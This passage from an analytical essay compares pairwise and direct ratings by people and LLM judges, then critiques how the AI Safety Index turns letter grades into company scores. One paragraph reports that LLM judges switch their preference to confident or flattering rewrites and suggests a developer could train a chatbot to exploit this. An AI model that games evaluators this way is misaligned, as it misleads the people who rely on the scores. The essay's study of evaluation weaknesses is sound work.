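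These scores depend on the other replies in the sets, so the tester should mix the replies thoroughly across sets or fit a model of choice similar to Bradley–Terry. The five comparisons from one set also aren't independent, because a single misreading can affect three of them. Best–worst scaling has no zero point either, so raters must pick a "most harmful" reply even when all four are harmless. Four short replies are easy to compare, but raters may well judge four long transcripts less carefully than two because they have to keep them all in mind.

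### Comparing and rating in experiments

Experiments with people mostly find that comparisons are more consistent than ratings, but the advantage varies. In the study of paintings, five experts in each of three genres rated 50 works from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a measure where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they used equal numbers of each. Some of the advantage may arise because comparisons allow finer distinctions than a five-point scale, which forces many ties among 50 paintings.

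The advantage was much smaller in Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. Professional translators evaluated machine translations of similar quality in three ways:

| Task | Agreement, Chinese to English | Agreement, English to German |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |
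| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Asking raters only to choose the better translation hardly improved agreement, though Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors. For German, agreement improved more when raters saw both translations and still marked every error. A safety team could try this by showing raters two replies together and having them mark what is dangerous in each. This would preserve information about how dangerous each reply is on its own, which is lost when raters only choose between them.

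*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons faster and more consistent than ratings, but with only eight participants.

The evidence is less favourable to comparisons when the judges are LLMs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies that a judge had rejected to make them sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering. The judge's preference switched to the rewritten reply in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in 9% of cases when it scored the replies separately. In another test, both replies followed all the formatting instructions that the judges were supposed to check. Judges gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie in 2% to 7% of comparisons.

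A developer could exploit this weakness by training a chatbot to sound confident. But direct scores can be stable simply because a judge that misses real differences between replies also misses many irrelevant ones. In the compressed scores that Girrbach and colleagues found, replies that GPT-4 could tell apart were often tied.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave the two replies in a pair average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and neither difference was statistically significant. The models still picked winners when they compared the replies, and often changed their verdicts when asked again. Such random changes do little harm to a Bradley–Terry score because they pull the win rate towards 50%. A consistent preference for an irrelevant feature does more harm, because repeated comparisons make it look like a reliable difference.

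Direct scores from a language model can order items well. On one data set in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores from Qwen-2.5-72B had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Bradley–Terry scores based on people's comparisons. Experts' direct scores had a correlation of 0.85.

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) suggests why pairwise comparisons can still look better than direct ratings. Their scores matched human scores more closely because of where they fell on the scale, not because they ranked the papers better, and the advantage disappeared after recalibration. A safety team that finds the same pattern could keep its direct ratings and use human judgements to adjust the pass mark.

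## A test case: the letter grades of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, publishes the AI Safety Index twice a year. The index gives AI companies letter grades like those American universities give students. The latest edition listed on the institute's home page is the fourth, which came out in July 2026.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and how it protects whistleblowers. They used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six domains. The institute codes an A+ as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7 and so on down to 0 for an F. It averages the experts' numbers within each domain, then averages the six domain means to get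 each company's score. Not every expert graded every domain, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential.

Reviewers graded only domains in their own field. The institute did not fix the weights of the indicators within a domain, so that reviewers could emphasise what they considered most critical. It accepts that this makes it harder to keep grades consistent between reviewers and between domains. It chose grading scales that describe absolute standards rather than ranks, so that companies of any size and from any country face the same expectations.

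These are the published grades:

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ |
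| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F |

### Sorting the letters

We can check for dominance by sorting each company's six letters from best to worst and comparing two companies position by position. One company dominates another if its letter is never worse and is better at least once. The institute doesn't list values for some letters, so the averages below use the standard American ones: 3.0 for a B, 2.7 for a B-, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, 1.7 for a C-, 1.3 for a D+, 1.0 for a D and 0.7 for a D-.

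| Company | Six letters, best to worst | Average of the letters | Published score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | B+, B, B-, B-, C+, D+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B-, C+, C+, C, C, D+ | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B-, C+, C, C, C-, D | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | C-, D+, D+, D+, D-, F | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Alibaba Cloud | C-, D, D-, D-, F, F | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Z.ai | C-, D, D-, F, F, F | 0.57 | 0.88 |
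| xAI | D, D, D-, F, F, F | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D-, D-, F, F, F, F | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | D-, F, F, F, F, F | 0.12 | 0.33 |

Each company dominates the one below it. With equal weights for the domains, no relabelling of the published letters can change this order.

It matches the published order except for Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Their letters differ only in governance, where Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai an F, yet Z.ai's score is higher by 0.01. This is possible because the institute calculates the score from the domain means before rounding them to letters, and Z.ai's means in other domains must be high enough to make up for governance. If five reviewers graded a domain and one changed a D to a D+, the company's score would rise by 0.3/5/6 = 0.01, which is as large as the gap between the two companies.

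The test also has a limit, because the institute converts the reviewers' grades to numbers and averages them before publishing a letter for each domain. Suppose three reviewers give one company F, F and B in a domain, and give another company three D-s. The means are 1.0 and 0.7, so the first company gets a D and the second a D-. If an F were worth −0.5 instead of 0, the first mean would fall to 0.67 and the second company would rank higher. The published letters could therefore change under a relabelling, and checking whether they do would require the individual grades.

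### The step from D- to F

Neighbouring passing grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but a D- and an F are 0.7 apart. The institute took this spacing from the grade-point system, where a failed course earns no credit. That system wasn't designed to express judgements about safety, though someone could defend a large step on the ground that a company with no safety framework is much worse than one with a poor framework. The size of the step matters a good deal because 18 of the 54 domain grades are Fs.

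The value given to an F also affected the order of the letters in the previous edition, from December 2025. The Future of Life Institute placed xAI fourth with 1.17 and Z.ai fifth with 1.12. Sorted from best to worst, xAI's letters were C, D+, D, D, F and F, and Z.ai's were C-, D+, D, D, D- and F. Neither company dominates, because xAI's best letter is higher (C against C-) and Z.ai's fifth letter is higher (D- against F). The usual values put Z.ai's letters ahead, because the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 and the step from C- to C only 0.3. If an F were worth more than 0.4, xAI's letters would be ahead.

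One of the key findings of the summer edition was that xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh. Its fourth place was fragile because five companies scored between 0.98 and 1.17, but its score then fell by 0.52, which is much harder to attribute to how the letter grades were coded as numbers.

### Rounding at the grade boundaries

OpenAI's score of 2.28 is closer to a C+ (2.3) than to a C (2.0), but the table and the Future of Life Institute's online scorecard both list it as a C. The institute appears to round down, giving a C+ only to companies that score at least 2.3. This rule fits all nine overall grades in the summer edition and all eight in the previous one. The text of the summer report, however, gives OpenAI a C+.

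The institute also seems to round each domain mean down to a letter. If it rounded to the nearest letter, Z.ai's six letters would allow a score of at most 0.82, but its actual score is 0.88. Rounding down also explains why every published score is higher than the average of the company's letters.

Rounding to the nearest value would change six of the nine overall grades. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would still fail. The institute cites the failing grades of one company each from the United States, China and Europe as evidence that inadequate safety is a global problem. The low scores support that conclusion under either rounding rule, but the number of failures depends on which rule is used.

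Rounding can also turn a trivial change into a downgrade. Between the two editions, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and its grade fell from C+ to C. Google DeepMind's score fell by more, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, although their scores are 0.27 apart, nearly a full step.

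Rounding down is a reasonable convention, since a company has to reach a standard to get the grade. But a reader who sees only the letters can't tell which companies are close to a boundary. The Future of Life Institute's web page also lists values only for A, B, C, D and F, so a visitor can't work out where a C+ begins.

### Domain weights and offsetting

Weighting the domains equally is also a choice. In five of the eight neighbouring pairs in the sorted table, changing the weights couldn't reverse the order of the companies' letters, because the higher-ranked company's letter is at least as good in every domain. The exceptions are Meta and Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai and xAI, and xAI and DeepSeek.

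Meta, for example, got a D- for current harms and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, but Meta did better in four of the other domains and equally badly in existential safety. Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta only if current harms counted more than three times as much as each of the other domains. That is a heavy weighting, but perhaps not an absurd one for someone who distrusts company policies, because the current harms domain covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments.

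The institute highlights existential safety, a company's preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems, because it considers planning for them a pressing need. But this domain probably affects the ranking less than any other. Its letters run only from F to D+, a range of 1.3 points, while those for governance run from F to B, a range of 3.0. Leaving out existential safety would not change the order of the companies' overall letters.

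An average also lets a good grade in one domain make up for a bad one in another. Anthropic's B+ for information sharing and D+ for existential safety average 2.3, the value of a C+. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 20/6 = 3.33 and get a B+ overall, a full letter above the best grade in the index. Yet the reviewers judged even the leading companies' efforts in existential safety "entirely inadequate", and publishing a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot) doesn't make a dangerous model any easier to control.

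Information sharing may also have more influence than its weight of one sixth suggests. The institute relies mainly on public information and concedes that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that publishes more scores higher on information sharing, and it can also score higher in the other domains because reviewers have more to credit.

Capping the overall grade at the company's worst domain grade would prevent offsetting. Anthropic and OpenAI would then get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. This rule uses only the order of the letters, although it assumes that a D means the same in every domain. But it would hide the large difference between Meta and Mistral, and give Meta no credit for improving anything except existential safety. A milder version would require a passing grade in existential safety for any overall grade above a D,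 which would lower Meta's D+ to a D and leave the other companies' grades unchanged.

### What the individual grades would show

The published figures give some evidence that the reviewers disagreed. If the institute rounds down, a domain mean that appears as an F can be anything below 0.7. Z.ai's score is high enough that the means behind its three Fs must average at least 0.3, so some reviewers must have given it passing grades in those domains. The institute's commentary on governance describes a similar disagreement. For Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that no retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported.

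Nobody outside the institute can measure how strict each reviewer is. The description of the process suggests that every reviewer assigned to a domain graded all nine companies in it. If so, differences in strictness largely cancel in comparisons between companies. They matter more in comparisons between domains, because different reviewers may have graded different domains, and those who specialise in existential risk may be stricter. The institute calls existential safety the weakest domain industry-wide. Its letters average 0.40, and those for governance, the next lowest, average 0.97. For strictness to explain the whole gap, the reviewers of existential safety would have to be almost two steps stricter than those of governance. Some difference is plausible, but one that large would be surprising.

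Changes between editions raise the same problem. Two of the eight reviewers from December 2025 had left the panel by the summer, and one new reviewer had joined. If seven people grade every domain, replacing one of them with someone who grades a single step (0.3) lower reduces every company's score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI's drop of 0.03. The institute also added two indicators on current harms, covering safety incidents and military use, so reviewers had different evidence to judge.

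The index also has no error bars. To estimate their size roughly, suppose five reviewers grade each of the six domains, their grades for a company have a standard deviation of 0.7, and their errors are independent. The standard error of a company's score is then 0.7/√30 = 0.13, and that of the difference between two companies is 0.18. With these invented figures, the gap of 0.69 between Google DeepMind and Meta would be clear, the gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be uncertain, and the gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be indistinguishable from noise. The real standard deviation could be much smaller or larger. The previous edition required only three reviewers for a domain score, so a single unusual grade could change it a lot.

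Two other assessments publish more about how they score companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each criterion, and gives its full method and the reasons for its scores so that others can check them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on 30 indicators, publishes the criteria for each, and reports that vague wording in the commitments was a main source of initial disagreement between scorers. These details let readers see how the scorers reached their scores, but they do not make the steps between scores equal.

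Keeping the reviewers' grades confidential is reasonable if it makes them more candid. In the freelance marketplace described earlier, employers' private ratings began to rise as soon as the site published averages of them. Publishing the grades without names might not protect the reviewers, because there are only seven of them and readers could guess who graded which domain. The institute could instead publish the number of reviewers for each domain and the range of each company's score when it leaves out one reviewer at a time. It could also recalculate the scores with an F worth 0.4 and report any changes in the companies' ranking, which would show whether the ranking depends on the largest step on the scale without revealing anyone's grades.
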